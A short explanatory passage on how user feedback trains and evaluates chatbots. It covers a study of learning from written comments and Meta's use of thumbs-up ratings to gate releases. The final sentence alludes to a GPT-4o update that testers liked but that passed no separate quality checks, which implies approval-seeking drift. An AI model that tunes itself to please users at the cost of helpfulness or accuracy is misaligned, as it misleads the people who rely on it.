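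Written comments may teach a model more than ratings do. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with two styles of feedback. Casual comments like an ordinary user's raised its accuracy from 27% to 32.8%, and precise comments like a professional reviewer's raised it to 35.3%. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds, so the simulated users may have known more mathematics than real users do.

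Ratings can also help developers decide what to release. Meta found that people who gave a larger share of thumbs-up on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week later, and people who gave more thumbs-down were less likely to. That may be partly because people who already like the chatbot are more likely both to click thumbs-up and to return. The company recommends using predicted hearts to block versions that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Without those checks, this rule would probably have allowed the GPT-4o update, since the people who tried it beforehand seemed to like it.
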